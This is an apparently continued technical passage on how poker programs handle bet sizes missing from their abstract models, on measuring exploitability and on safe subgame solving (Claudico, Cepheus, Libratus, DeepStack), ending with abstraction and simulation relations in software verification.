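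They then measured the losses in Texas hold'em, with stacks of \$1,000 and a big blind of \$2. One opponent never looked at its cards. It called until three public cards were showing and after that folded to any bet. If nobody had bet, it made the largest bet that the program would treat as pot-sized, and one card later the smallest bet that the program would treat as all-in. It won \$27.01 a hand, or 13.5 big blinds. Another opponent used the program's own strategy but bet large with the best quarter of its hands and small with the rest, keeping both sizes within the range that the program would treat as the same bet. It won \$5.42 a hand. For comparison, the winner of the 2008 competition, which used hard translation, had beaten the runner-up by \$0.22 a hand.

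Two more opponents bet 75 or 125 per cent of the pot because those were the sizes in their own abstract games. The program had to translate these bets too, but it came within a cent a hand of breaking even. A bet size missing from the program's abstract game costs it little on average unless the opponent chose that size to make the program misread the bet, in which case the loss can be very large.

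### Soft translation

Schnizlein and colleagues proposed randomising the reading so that no bet size has a single predictable interpretation. In this soft translation, a bet $b$ between the neighbouring abstract sizes $b_1$ and $b_2$ has a weight for each:

$$S_1 = \frac{b_1/b - b_1/b_2}{1 - b_1/b_2}, \qquad S_2 = \frac{b/b_2 - b_1/b_2}{1 - b_1/b_2}.$$

The program treats the bet as $b_1$ with probability $S_1/(S_1+S_2)$ and as $b_2$ otherwise. A bet equal to one of the abstract sizes always counts as that size. In the earlier example, the program treats a bet of 99 as pot-sized 51 per cent of the time and as all-in 49 per cent of the time. It keeps the same interpretation for the rest of the hand so that its record of the bet can't change partway through.

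The opponent that ignored its cards now lost \$5.66 a hand instead of winning \$27.01. The one that varied its bet sizes still won, but only \$1.50 a hand. Both opponents were designed to attack hard translation, so these results don't establish a worst case for soft translation. The table gives the worst case in Leduc hold'em, measured as the program's losses to a best response, in antes per hand, for each seat the opponent can take. For comparison, a program that always folds loses 1 ante per hand.

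| Bets in the model | Hard, opponent first | Soft, opponent first | Hard, opponent second | Soft, opponent second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-in | 1.19 | 0.59 | 1.61 | 0.88 |
| Pot, all-in | 1.44 | 0.92 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| Pot, double pot, all-in | 1.18 | 0.84 | 1.23 | 1.12 |
| Half pot, pot, all-in | 0.76 | 0.38 | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Half pot, pot, double pot, all-in | 0.41 | 0.23 | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Soft translation lowered exploitability in every case, including three other models that the table omits. But even the program with four bet sizes still lost 0.23 or 0.41 antes a hand, and adding a pot-sized bet to the all-in model made soft translation worse in both seats, another case of a refinement that hurts. (Waugh and colleagues' figures for similar Leduc models are much lower, but they used a different translation rule and a fixed list of 12 bets.)

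Randomising between two strategies can't restore the guarantee. An equilibrium strategy mixes actions in exact proportions calculated for one particular game, and Schnizlein and colleagues warn that blending two such strategies can have unpredictable results. The right reply to a bet of 99 may be in neither the strategy for a bet of 10 nor the one for 1,000. Schnizlein and colleagues also write that the worst case is no longer bounded once the opponent makes a move outside the abstract game.

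### The pseudo-harmonic mapping

The ratio rule and its soft version were heuristics. In 2013 Ganzfried and Sandholm, in *Action Translation in Extensive-Form Games with Large Action Spaces*, instead began from properties that any translation rule ought to have. Let $A$ and $B$ be the nearest abstract sizes below and above the opponent's bet $x$, and let $f(x)$ be the probability of reading $x$ as $A$. Sandholm lists the five requirements:

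- The program reads a bet that is in the model as itself, so $f(A) = 1$ and $f(B) = 0$.
- As $x$ moves from $A$ towards $B$, $f(x)$ falls.
- Multiplying all the amounts by the same factor changes nothing.
- $f$ changes smoothly with $x$.
- $f$ changes smoothly with $A$ and $B$.

Hard translation violates the smoothness requirement for $x$, because a one-chip change in the bet can flip its translation from one size to the other. Soft translation has trouble when the lower size is a check and a check counts as a bet of zero, because its formula then never maps a bet to a check, however tiny the bet is.

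The rule they proposed, the pseudo-harmonic mapping, expresses all bets as multiples of the pot:

$$f(x) = \frac{(B - x)(1 + A)}{(B - A)(1 + x)}.$$

It comes from a very small model of bluffing called the clairvoyance game. Player 1 has a winning or a losing hand with equal probability and knows which. The pot is 1, player 1 may bet any amount $x$, and player 2, who doesn't know the hand, calls or folds. If player 2 calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns player 1 an average of $(1-c) - cx$. Player 2 wants bluffing to be worth exactly as much as giving up, which is zero, so $c = 1/(1+x)$. A program that knows only how to answer $A$ and $B$ can call with this probability if it mixes the two answers in the right proportion:

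$$f(x)\,\frac{1}{1+A} + \bigl(1 - f(x)\bigr)\frac{1}{1+B} = \frac{1}{1+x}.$$

Solving for $f(x)$ gives the mapping.

In the running example, the bet of 99 into a pot of 10 is 9.9 times the pot, with $A = 1$ and $B = 100$. The formula gives $f = 0.167$, so the program treats the bet as pot-sized one time in six and as all-in otherwise. In the clairvoyance game, it would call half the time against a pot-sized bet and 1 per cent of the time against the all-in bet. Overall, it would call 9.2 per cent of the time, which is the correct rate for a bet of this size. It would call 50 per cent of the time with hard translation and about 26 per cent with soft translation.

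A rule that divides the probability in proportion to distance also satisfies the five requirements, but Sandholm reports that it is highly exploitable. It would treat the bet of 99 as pot-sized 91 per cent of the time. The case for the pseudo-harmonic mapping therefore depends on the clairvoyance game, which has a single bet and no further cards, and on experiments. Programs using the new mapping were less exploitable than programs using the earlier ones in that game, in Leduc hold'em and in three-card Kuhn poker. The mapping also performed competitively against the programs entered in the 2012 competition, and most of the leading teams adopted it.

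Ganzfried and Sandholm also found that a designer can improve a program by adding actions to its model that an optimal player would never take, and by leaving out actions that an optimal player would take. In the clairvoyance game, for example, an optimal player 1 either checks or bets everything, so a model with just those two actions contains all the optimal play. But if player 2 relies on hard translation, it reads every smaller bet as all-in and almost always folds, so player 1 can bluff while risking almost nothing. Adding a pot-sized bet to the model reduces the damage, even though no optimal opponent would make that bet. Looking only at what good players do is therefore the wrong way to choose bet sizes, because the program also needs responses to bad bets.

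### Claudico against four professionals

In the spring of 2015, Claudico, a Carnegie Mellon University program that used this mapping, played 80,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em against four leading specialists in the game. The organisers dealt each set of cards twice with the sides reversed, to reduce the effect of luck. In *My Reflections on the First Man vs. Machine No-Limit Texas Hold 'em* (2015), Ganzfried, one of Claudico's three developers, reports that the humans won by 732,713 chips, or about 0.092 big blinds per hand, and calls this a relatively decisive win.

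The university's announcement, *Pros Rake In More Chips Than Computer Program During Poker Contest* (Spice and Watts, 2015), called the result a statistical tie. Both descriptions rest on the same calculation, which found the margin significant at the 90 per cent level but not at 95. Luck would therefore produce a gap this large in 5 to 10 per cent of matches between equally strong sides. Among the individual players, Bjorn Li finished 529,033 chips ahead, while Jason Les finished 80,482 behind.

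Ganzfried blames two of Claudico's worst hands on misread bets. In one, Claudico held an ace and a four of the same suit and folded before any public card appeared, with about half of its 20,000 chips already in the pot. Calling would have been profitable if Claudico won about a quarter of the time, and against the opponent's pair of nines it would have won a third. But the program had translated an earlier raise to a smaller size, so it was using a strategy for a hand in which it had put in about 7,000 chips rather than nearly 10,000.

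In the other hand, the opponent made a raise slightly below the smallest one in Claudico's model. The mapping had about a 3 per cent chance of treating the raise as a call, and it did so here. Claudico later folded a strong hand to an all-in bet after putting in three quarters of its chips. Doug Polk, one of the four professionals, went through the logs with Ganzfried after the match and agreed that both folds would have been reasonable if the pots had been as small as the program had recorded.

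These hands show how the failure happens, but Ganzfried doesn't estimate how much of the total loss came from misread bets. An abstract game small enough to solve has room for only a few bet sizes, so even a better formula would sometimes treat a bet as one of a quite different size. The error can then grow, since the program chooses its later bets as fractions of the pot and its strategy is based on the wrong pot size. Some of the University of Alberta's programs tried to make the real pot match the recorded one by placing a bet they would otherwise have avoided. In the last betting round, Claudico computed a new strategy using the true pot size, an early form of the re-solving that later programs used throughout a hand.

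The mistake in a third hand had a different cause. Claudico bluffed about 19,000 chips into a pot of 1,700 on a board with three spades, without holding a spade. Big bluffs can be part of optimal play, but on such a board they work better with a spade in hand, because it makes an opposing flush less likely. Claudico's model merged equally weak hands with and without a spade, so the program could not favor the hands with a spade when bluffing.

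### A lower bound on exploitability

Nobody could compute a full best response in no-limit Texas hold'em, so Lisý and Bowling designed local best response, a substitute that takes less computation. It requires a program that can output, at any point in a hand, the probability of each action for every pair of private cards the program could hold.

There are 1,326 possible two-card hands. Local best response starts by assigning equal probability to every hand that doesn't include any of its own cards. After each action by the program, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the program would have taken that action with that hand, then rescales the results to add up to one. This applies Bayes' rule to each hand separately, without merging any.

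To choose its own action, it assumes that the program may fold immediately but that otherwise nobody will bet again before the cards are shown. Let $P$ be the pot, $k$ the cost of calling, $\varphi$ the chance that the program folds to a raise of $a$, and $w$ the chance of winning against the hands that don't fold. The raise is then worth

$$U(a) = \varphi P + (1 - \varphi)\bigl[w(P + a) - (1 - w)(k + a)\bigr].$$

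The method values a call in a similar way, counts a fold as zero, and takes the action with the highest value.

These choices form a legal poker strategy, which cannot win more on average than a best response. Its average winnings are therefore a lower bound on exploitability, apart from sampling error. This bound can be far too low because the method looks only one action ahead. Against a player who always calls, it went all-in as soon as its chance of winning exceeded a half, and won 34 big blinds a hand. When Lisý and Bowling made it wait until the last two betting rounds to bet, it won 49, close to the true maximum of about 50.

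The bound can be negative. The four-action program with full card information loses 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand to the best opponent limited to the program's own bet sizes, yet it beat local best response under the same limit by 536 thousandths. Beating local best response therefore doesn't prove that a program is safe, although a large loss to it does prove that the program is exploitable. Giving local best response more options doesn't reliably improve the bound. *The Advantage Regret-Matching Actor-Critic* (2020) tested three versions of it against a program that learned by playing a four-action version of no-limit hold'em. Only the version limited to folding and calling exploited the program.

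### Merged cards and missing bets

Lisý and Bowling used the method on four competition programs: two versions of Alberta's Hyperborean, the 2016 runner-up Slumbot, and Act1, which placed third that year. The 2016 winner was not available in time. The table gives the average winnings of local best response, in thousandths of a big blind per hand, when it could bet only in the last two rounds.

| Bets allowed to local best response | Hyperborean 2013 | Hyperborean 2014 | Slumbot | Act1 |
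|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pot, all-in | 4,040 | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 |
| The sizes in the program's own model | 4,743 | 4,789 | – | – |
| 56 sizes | 5,062 | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 |

Even allowing for sampling error, every program's exploitability was above 3,180, more than four times the 750 for always folding. The competition results did not reveal this, because every match between two of the top three programs was decided by fewer than 24 thousandths. Act1 lost to Slumbot in the competition but lost the least in this test.

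Lisý and Bowling attribute most of these losses to the grouping of different hands, not to unusual bets. They point to the middle row, where every bet is in the program's own model. No translation takes place there and the record of the betting is accurate, but the Hyperborean programs still lost more than 4,700. The programs had solved their abstract games quite precisely, so the likely cause was the grouping of hands. Lisý and Bowling didn't know the exact bet sizes in the other two models, but pot-sized and all-in bets were almost certainly among them, and using those bets alone was enough to win thousands.

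Adding bets from outside the model raised the winnings against the 2013 Hyperborean by only 319, and didn't raise them at all against the 2014 version. This is weaker evidence than the middle row, because the winnings with and without these bets are both lower bounds, and the difference between two lower bounds can be much smaller than the difference between the true values. Against Slumbot, local best response won less with 56 bet sizes than with two, which couldn't happen to a perfect opponent. So merging cards was enough by itself to explain losses of this size, but it is unknown how much more a perfect opponent could have won with bets from outside the model.

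The four-action program merges no cards, so it isolates the effect of missing bets. Its loss rose from 90 to 2,403 when its opponent had 56 bet sizes. Under hard translation, local best response still won 1,849 using only the smallest legal bet, bets of two, four and eight times the pot, and all-in. Randomised translation reduced the loss with 56 sizes by less than a fifth, to about 1,981.

With a fixed amount of memory, a designer who kept every card distinct had room for very few bet sizes and could add more only by merging cards. Merged cards and missing bet sizes are weaknesses that suit different opponents. Local best response could exploit merged cards because it had access to the program's entire strategy. A person at the table has no such access but can still find out which bets a program treats as the same. Polk and the other professionals won about 92 thousandths of a big blind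 a hand from Claudico, a small fraction of what local best response won from similar programs.

Lisý and Bowling concluded that coming close to equilibrium in the full no-limit game would take a substantial change of approach. Within a few years, *Search in Imperfect Information Games* described programs based on abstraction as mostly obsolete and soft translation as a "Band-Aid on a bullet wound". It argues that a program that models bets of 10,000 and 15,000, but nothing in between, cannot calculate what calling a bet of 12,000 would really cost relative to the pot.

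## How poker programs closed the gap

Lossless abstraction shrinks a game in such a way that an equilibrium of the smaller game is still an equilibrium of the real one. In poker, a solver can do this by merging equivalent hands. The rules treat the four suits alike, so before any public card appears, the king and queen of hearts play exactly like the king and queen of spades. In 2005 Andrew Gilpin and Tuomas Sandholm used a program that finds such symmetries automatically to solve Rhode Island hold'em, a research game with one private card per player and two public cards. The game tree has 3.1 billion nodes, by Sandholm's count, but only 3.94 million information sets remain after the symmetries are removed.

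Merging hands that differ only by suit makes a game at most 24 times smaller, because four suits can be rearranged in 24 ways. Bowling and colleagues report that this leaves $1.38 \times 10^{13}$ information sets in limit hold'em. No-limit hold'em would still have more than $10^{160}$. To fit a game of that size into a computer, a designer also has to merge situations that a good player would treat differently.

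### Bounds on the error

If merging has a cost, the designer would at least like to know a limit on it. Kroer and Sandholm (2018), in *A Unified Framework for Extensive-Form Game Abstraction with Bounds*, match every situation and outcome of the real game with one in the abstract game, then compare the payoffs and the probabilities of chance events such as the deal. In the simplest case, the chance probabilities agree exactly and matched outcomes never differ in payoff by more than $\delta$. Suppose that no player of the abstract game can gain more than $\varepsilon'$ by changing strategy alone. Then no player of the real game can gain more than

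$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon' + 2\delta.$$

To see why, let $\sigma$ be the strategies in the real game and $d$ the same strategies after one player has deviated. Write $\sigma'$ and $d'$ for their counterparts in the abstract game, and $u$ and $u'$ for that player's average payoff in the two games. Then

$$u(d) \le u'(d') + \delta \le u'(\sigma') + \varepsilon' + \delta \le u(\sigma) + \varepsilon' + 2\delta.$$

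The player loses at most $\delta$ each time they move between the games and gains at most $\varepsilon'$ within the abstract game. If the chance probabilities also differ, the bound grows by the difference in probability times the payoffs at stake.

The argument works only if every real deviation has a counterpart $d'$ that does about as well, and similar payoffs don't guarantee that one exists. Kroer and Sandholm give a counterexample. A coin lands heads or tails, and player 1 goes left or right. Player 2, who gains nothing either way, then decides whether player 1 receives an amount $v$ or nothing. The payoffs are the same for both sides of the coin, so a model that hides the coin from player 1 has a payoff error of zero. Suppose player 2 rewards left after heads and right after tails. If player 1 sees the coin, they can always get $v$, but if they can't see it, they get $v/2$ on average,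 whatever they do. In a second, zero-sum example, merging again creates no payoff error, but a player loses half a point because of it in a game with about one point at stake.

The earlier bounds exclude such cases by requiring matched outcomes to follow the same sequence of decisions in the abstract game. The best abstractions used in practice don't meet this requirement. Kroer and Sandholm also derive an exact formula for the error without this requirement, but it depends on the chosen strategy and on a best response to it in the full game. A designer who could compute that best response could instead measure exploitability directly.

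These bounds can also be loose for poker because the largest payoff difference $\delta$ can be very large. Two hands of nearly equal strength differ in payoff by a whole pot whenever one beats the opponent and the other doesn't. The 2018 bounds are tighter because they replace some of these maximums with averages, but they still have the requirement on sequences of decisions.

A designer can also let an algorithm decide what to merge. *Automated Construction* (2018) describes methods that start from a very coarse game and add back information where the strategy turns out to need it. They came close to an equilibrium of the original game with as few as 0.9 per cent of its information sets. The methods save memory, but they must traverse the full game tree, so they can't handle games too large for that. The newer learned abstractions of Kim and Sandholm and of Li and Huang (both 2026) have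 so far been tested only by measuring exploitability in toy games and endgames.

### Leaving the opponent whole

Waugh and colleagues' Theorem 3 had already shown that abstraction is safe when the solver simplifies only the player's own side. But for limit hold'em, the standard algorithm would have needed 140 terabytes of memory just for the unabstracted opponent. *Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced CFR-BR, a method that avoids storing that opponent.

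The standard algorithm, counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), works by reducing each player's regret: how much more they would have won, on average, with the best single strategy in hindsight. If both players' regrets shrink to zero, their average strategies approach an equilibrium. In CFR-BR, the abstracted player learns as before, but the opponent plays a best response to that player's current strategy in every round of learning. Such an opponent never has positive regret, because replying afresh to each strategy earns at least as much as one fixed reply to all of them:

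$$\max_{\sigma_2} \sum_t u_2(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2) \le \sum_t \max_{\sigma_2} u_2(\sigma_1^t, \sigma_2).$$

The solver can compute a best response when needed and then discard it. Computing a complete best response in every round of training still took too long, so Johanson and colleagues split the game. In the first two betting rounds, the opponent learns by ordinary CFR. After that, the solver samples the public cards and computes a best response only for the play that can follow them. The opponent then needs about one gigabyte of memory, even with 48 processors working at once.

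Before CFR-BR, the least exploitable limit hold'em strategy known came from Alberta's 2011 competition program and lost 104.4 thousandths of a big blind per hand to a best response. CFR-BR found a strategy in the same abstraction that lost 41.2. In a smaller abstraction, ordinary CFR's exploitability fell to 277 and then rose to 305 with further computation, while CFR-BR's fell to 93. CFR-BR avoids overfitting to the model because it reduces exploitability in the real game. Another CFR-BR strategy was small enough to fit on a floppy disk, and its exploitability of 218 was lower than that of most 2010 competition programs that had been measured.

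These strategies did worse in matches against other programs, losing between 17 and 26 thousandths per hand to ordinary CFR strategies from the same abstractions. An ordinary strategy is an equilibrium within its abstraction, so no other strategy in that abstraction can beat it. A strategy that guards against moves outside the abstraction plays less well inside it. A team that chose its program by playing matches would have rejected the safer one.

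CFR-BR still has to consider every action the opponent could really take in the part of the game it samples. That is feasible in limit hold'em, where bet sizes are fixed, but not in no-limit, where there are thousands of them.

### Limit hold'em without abstraction

In 2015 Bowling and colleagues solved limit hold'em with no abstraction beyond suit symmetries. Storing the strategy and regrets in the usual way would have taken 262 terabytes. They rounded and compressed the numbers to fit in 11 terabytes, spread over the disks of 200 computers.

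They also used a faster algorithm, CFR+. In ordinary CFR, an action that has done badly builds up a large negative regret, and the solver may not try it again until long after it becomes useful. CFR+ resets any negative regret to zero, so the solver tries such an action again as soon as it would help. The computation made 1,579 passes over the game in 68.5 days, using 900 years of processor time.

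The resulting strategy, Cepheus, has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per hand, just under the level at which Bowling and colleagues call the game essentially solved. They confirmed the figure by computing a best response in the real game, so it is the most Cepheus can lose on average to any opponent. The same calculation shows that with perfect play the dealer wins between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per hand on average. Visitors to the project's website could play against Cepheus and look up its strategy. With the same access to any earlier program, an opponent could have exploited it heavily.

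Matches against Cepheus were again a poor guide to a program's worst case. Alberta's 2007 competition program lost only 27 thousandths per hand to Cepheus but 298 to a best response. The 2009 program lost 19 to Cepheus, less than its predecessors, but its exploitability was 441, compared with 235 for the program that had played professionals in 2008. The 2009 program's designers had solved the abstract game in separate fragments so that they could use a much more detailed model, and that method came with no guarantee about exploitability.

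### Solving part of a game safely

A chess program can analyse a position without knowing how it arose, but a poker program can't analyse one part of a game in isolation, because the right play there depends on what the opponent could have earned elsewhere. Brown and Sandholm (2017), in *Safe and Nested Subgame Solving for Imperfect-Information Games*, illustrate this with a coin game. Player 1 sees how the coin landed and either sells it or lets player 2 guess the side. Selling earns player 1 50 cents if the coin landed heads and loses 50 cents if it landed tails. If player 2 guesses instead, player 1 loses a dollar when the guess is correct and wins a dollar when it is wrong.

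Player 2 should guess heads a quarter of the time. Keeping the coin is then worth 50 cents with heads and minus 50 cents with tails, the same as selling it. Player 1 therefore averages zero. If tails were the valuable side to sell, player 2 should guess heads three quarters of the time, even though the guessing game is unchanged.

Suppose player 2 has a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and wants to improve only the guessing. In the blueprint, player 1 keeps the coin three quarters of the time when it is heads and half the time when it is tails. Player 2 guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time, and otherwise forfeits a dollar. Player 1's best response to this is to sell heads and keep tails, which wins 50 cents on average.

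Player 2 can end up worse off than before by assuming that player 1 follows the blueprint. Under that assumption, heads accounts for 60 per cent of the coins that player 1 keeps, so player 2 should always guess heads. That is correct if player 1 does follow the blueprint, but player 1 can still sell heads and keep tails, which now wins 75 cents on average. Brown and Sandholm call solving the subgame under this assumption unsafe subgame solving.

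Safe subgame solving drops the assumption about how player 1 reached the guessing game. Instead, the solver gives player 1 an imaginary option to leave that game and collect what a best response would have earned against the blueprint, which is zero with heads and 50 cents with tails. Player 2 can always hold player 1 to these amounts by returning to the blueprint, so the new strategy never has to concede more with either side of the coin, and exploitability can't rise.

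A version called Maxmargin is designed to push player 1's earnings as far below those amounts as possible. Here it guesses heads five eighths of the time, which reduces player 1's best average from 50 cents to 37.5 cents. Brown and Sandholm's version, Reach, also accounts for the 50-cent sale that a player who keeps heads has passed up. Player 2 can therefore let player 1 earn more with heads and concentrate on tails.

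The researchers tested the methods in a version of no-limit hold'em that ends after the second betting round. The blueprints came from abstractions that sorted hands into 200, 2,000 or 30,000 groups, and the solver then solved the second round again without grouping hands. The table shows exploitability in thousandths of a big blind per hand.

| Strategy for the second round | 200 groups | 2,000 groups | 30,000 groups |
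|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 283.7 | 165.2 | 41.4 |
| Unsafe solving | 65.6 | 38.2 | 396.8 |
| Basic safe solving | 179.6 | 101.7 | 23.1 |
| Reach with Maxmargin | 134.0 | 72.2 | 18.8 |
| Reach with estimated values | 49.3 | 38.5 | 9.8 |

Unsafe solving did very well with the two coarser blueprints but made the best blueprint nearly ten times as exploitable. Someone who had tested only the coarser ones would have had no warning of this. The safe methods improved the coarser blueprints less but never made any blueprint worse.

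### Estimated values and Theorem 2

The method in the last row of the table doesn't guarantee doing at least as well as the blueprint. That guarantee is weak when the blueprint is bad, because the imaginary option then gives player 1 too much and player 2 has little reason to defend better. Brown and Sandholm replaced that amount with an estimate of what player 1 would earn if both sides played well. Their Theorem 2 proves a limit on the damage from a wrong estimate.

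Let $\sigma_2^*$ be the least exploitable strategy that player 2 could reach by changing play only in the subgames, meaning the parts being solved again. Let $\Delta$ be the largest error in the estimated value of entering any of these subgames with any hidden hand. Maxmargin then gives a strategy $\sigma_2'$ with

$$\mathrm{exp}(\sigma_2') \le \mathrm{exp}(\sigma_2^*) + 2\Delta,$$

where $\mathrm{exp}$ is exploitability. The theorem assumes that both players can see every action, as they can in poker.

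The factor of 2 arises because the error in the estimates counts twice. Against $\sigma_2^*$, player 1 would earn at most $\Delta$ more than the estimate for any hand. Maxmargin picks the strategy that minimizes player 1's largest excess over the estimates, so that excess is also at most $\Delta$. The estimate may itself be too high by up to $\Delta$, so player 1 earns at most $2\Delta$ more than the true value.

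With this bound, an abstract game now only needs to give good estimates of what each hand is worth, which seems to be much easier than yielding a good strategy. Brown and Sandholm built an abstraction with 0.02 per cent of the full game's size. Its strategies were poor: a best response won 112 thousandths per hand against one seat's strategy and 21 against the other's. But it put the value of the game for the second player at 35, and the true figure was 37.

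This agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that $\Delta$ is small. The 35 and 37 are averages over the whole game, where errors for different hands can cancel, while $\Delta$ is the largest error at any entry to any subgame. Finding $\Delta$ would require the values of $\sigma_2^*$, which nobody has for no-limit Texas hold'em. For that game, Theorem 2 shows which quantity has to be accurate but does not give a number for exploitability.

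### Answering the bet that was made

Subgame solving can also handle off-tree bets. If the opponent bets 101, the program builds a new subgame that starts with that bet and solves it while the opponent waits, instead of treating the bet as 100. The program repeats this for each further off-tree bet, which is why Brown and Sandholm call the method nested.

They compared it with action translation in a variant of the cut-down game that allowed bets of a half, three quarters and the whole of the pot. The program's model lacked the three-quarter bet but included the other two. With the pseudo-harmonic mapping, the best translation rule available, the program's exploitability was still 1,465 thousandths of a big blind per hand, about twice what a player loses by folding every hand of Texas hold'em. With nested solving, it was between 119 and 150, depending on the version.

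Nested solving in this form isn't strictly safe. To guarantee that a new response is no worse than the old one, the solver needs an old response to compare it with, and the only one available comes from action translation. Brown and Sandholm instead used values estimated from a model in which the opponent can't make the unexpected bet. They report that a few near-optimal bet sizes in the model are usually enough for good estimates.

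Their program Libratus combined these methods. It played the early part of each hand from an abstract strategy. When the hand reached the third betting round, it computed a new strategy for the rest of the hand, and it did so again after every bet by the opponent. In January 2017 it played 120,000 hands of no-limit hold'em over 20 days against four leading specialists and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. Less than two years earlier, Claudico had lost to a similar team by about 92 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

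*DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) went further with a program that computes its strategy anew at every decision instead of in advance. Between decisions, the program keeps only the probabilities of its own possible hands and, for each hand the opponent might hold, a limit on what the opponent can expect to earn. Updating these doesn't require knowing which bet the opponent made, so the program doesn't need to translate that bet.

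The rest of the game is too big to solve from an early decision, so DeepStack looks a few actions ahead and uses a neural network to estimate the value of each hand after that. If the estimates are wrong by less than $\epsilon$ and the solver makes $T$ passes at each decision, then exploitability is below

$$k_1 \epsilon + \frac{k_2}{\sqrt{T}},$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ are constants that depend on the game. Like Theorem 2, this turns accurate values into a limit on losses.

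The version of DeepStack that played people did not satisfy the theorem's conditions. To act within seconds, it looked ahead using only folding, calling, two or three bet sizes and going all-in, and Moravčík and colleagues state that this voids the guarantee. The network's main training examples also came from games in which players could only fold, call, bet the pot or bet everything. DeepStack's model of future play therefore still left out bets, but its record of the hand so far was exact.

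Tests suggest this matters a great deal. DeepStack won an average of 0.492 big blinds per hand over 44,852 hands against 33 professionals, and beat 10 of the 11 who finished their 3,000-hand matches by a statistically significant margin. Local best response, which had won multiple big blinds per hand from the leading abstraction-based programs, lost more than 0.35 big blinds per hand to DeepStack under every setting that Moravčík and colleagues tried.

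### No upper limit for no-limit hold'em

DeepStack's result against local best response puts no upper limit on its exploitability, because the four-action program had also beaten that method in one test despite its weaknesses. Moravčík and colleagues rightly conclude that either DeepStack is much less exploitable than the earlier programs or finding its weaknesses takes a more sophisticated search. The match results leave the same two possibilities open, since none of the professionals had access to the programs' strategies. Limit hold'em has a measured worst case of 0.986, whereas the evidence for the no-limit programs consists of a theorem whose conditions they don't meet and strong results against the opponents they have faced.

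Even an exact equilibrium would protect a player only in a two-player zero-sum game. Suppose three players each choose heads or tails, and anyone alone in their choice pays one dollar to each of the others, so the payments always add up to zero. If all three choose heads, nobody can gain by switching alone, so this is an equilibrium. But if two of them switch to tails, the third loses two dollars every round by sticking with heads. Kroer and Sandholm's error bounds apply to games with any number of players, but with three or more they limit only what one player can gain by deviating alone, not what a player can lose when the others change together.

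## When a proof about an abstraction carries over

Ordinary programs have too many states to check one by one, as no-limit poker does. Ten 32-bit variables can take $2^{320}$ combinations of values, or about $10^{96}$. People who verify software use smaller models too, but they make sure the model can do everything the program can do, even though it can usually do more. Such a model is called an over-approximation. If no run of the model ends badly, no run of the program does either, because the model's runs include all of the program's.

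### A machine with six states

In one example, a laser cutter locks its lid before the laser comes on. The laser must never be on while the lid is open, so the machine must never get from state 1 to state 6.

| State | Lid | Laser | Possible next states |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | open | off | 2 |
| 2 | closed, unlocked | off | 1, 3 |
| 3 | closed, locked | off | 2, 4 |
| 4 | closed, locked | on | 3 |
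| 5 | closed, unlocked | on | 2, 6 |
| 6 | open | on | 5 |

States 5 and 6 lead to each other, but no other state leads to either, so the machine is safe. A modeller can reach the same conclusion with five states by merging 2 and 3. Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues build such models in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement* (2000) using a rule called existential abstraction, which gives the model a step from one group of states to another whenever at least one real state in the first group has a step to a real state in the second. The merged state therefore leads to 1, to 4 and to itself. The model can go from an open lid to a working laser in two steps, where the real machine needs three, but it still can't reach state 6.

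Now suppose the lock is an electromagnet, and a dip in the supply voltage can release it while the laser stays on. The real machine then has a step from state 4 to state 5, and anyone who lifts the lid at that moment puts it in state 6. Existential abstraction would copy the new step into the model, and a search of the model would find the danger. But a modeller who works only from the controller's code, which has no variable for the voltage, leaves the step out. The model and its proof then stay the same, and the proof is still correct, but the machine can injure someone. The model has become an under-approximation, like the four-action poker game.

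### Simulation relations

To show that a model leaves nothing out, verifiers look for a simulation relation. This is a set $R$ of pairs $(s, m)$, each matching a real state $s$ with a model state $m$. It must satisfy three conditions:

- The two starting states form a pair.
- Paired states agree on everything the property mentions, such as whether the state is dangerous.
- The model can match every real step: if $(s, m) \in R$ and the real system can go from $s$ to $s'$, then the model can go from $m$ to some $m'$ with $(s', m') \in R$.

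Suppose the real system could reach a dangerous state by the steps $s_0 \to s_1 \to \dots \to s_n$. The first condition pairs $s_0$ with the model's starting state $m_0$. By the third, the model can step from $m_0$ to a state $m_1$ paired with $s_1$, then to an $m_2$ paired with $s_2$, and so on up to $m_n$. By the second condition, $m_n$ is dangerous too. So if the model can't reach a dangerous state, the real system can't either.

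The voltage dip breaks the third condition. The real machine can go from 4 to 5, where the laser is on, but the model's only step from 4 leads to the merged state, where the laser is off. A verifier would detect this only if the description of the real machine included the voltage dip. For software, that description is usually the source code, and a tool can build the model from it automatically. The resulting proof covers the code but still relies on assumptions about how the lock and the power supply behave.

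The proof also carries over if each complete run of the real system looks the same as some run of the model. Simulation is stricter, because each matching step must be chosen before the system's next step is known, but it is much easier to check. Chatterjee, Chaubal and Kamath (2012), in *Faster Algorithms for Alternating Refinement Relations*, note that checking simulation takes polynomial time, whereas comparing complete runs is PSPACE-complete, so in practice the time needed can grow exponentially.

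Besides safety, the guarantee also covers other statements about all runs, such as that every request eventually gets an answer. It doesn't cover statements that some run is possible. For example, if the lock jams so that state 3 never leads back to state 2, the operator can no longer open the lid once it has locked. In the model, the merged state still leads to state 1 because state 2 does, so the model wrongly shows that the operator can always get the lid open.

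### False alarms

Extra behaviour in a model can prevent the proof of a true safety claim, though it can't make a false one provable. Suppose the modeller ignores the lock and merges state 4 with 5 as well as 2 with 3. State 5 leads to 6, so the merged state does too, and the model allows a run in which the lid closes, the laser turns on and the lid then opens. The real machine can't do this because it reaches state 4 but never state 5. Verifiers call such a run a spurious counterexample.

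Clarke and colleagues give the example of a traffic light that cycles through red, green and yellow. A model of the light merges green and yellow into one state, "go". Because green leads to yellow, "go" can lead back to itself, and the model contains a run that stays on "go" forever. A verifier therefore can't use this model to prove that the light always turns red again.

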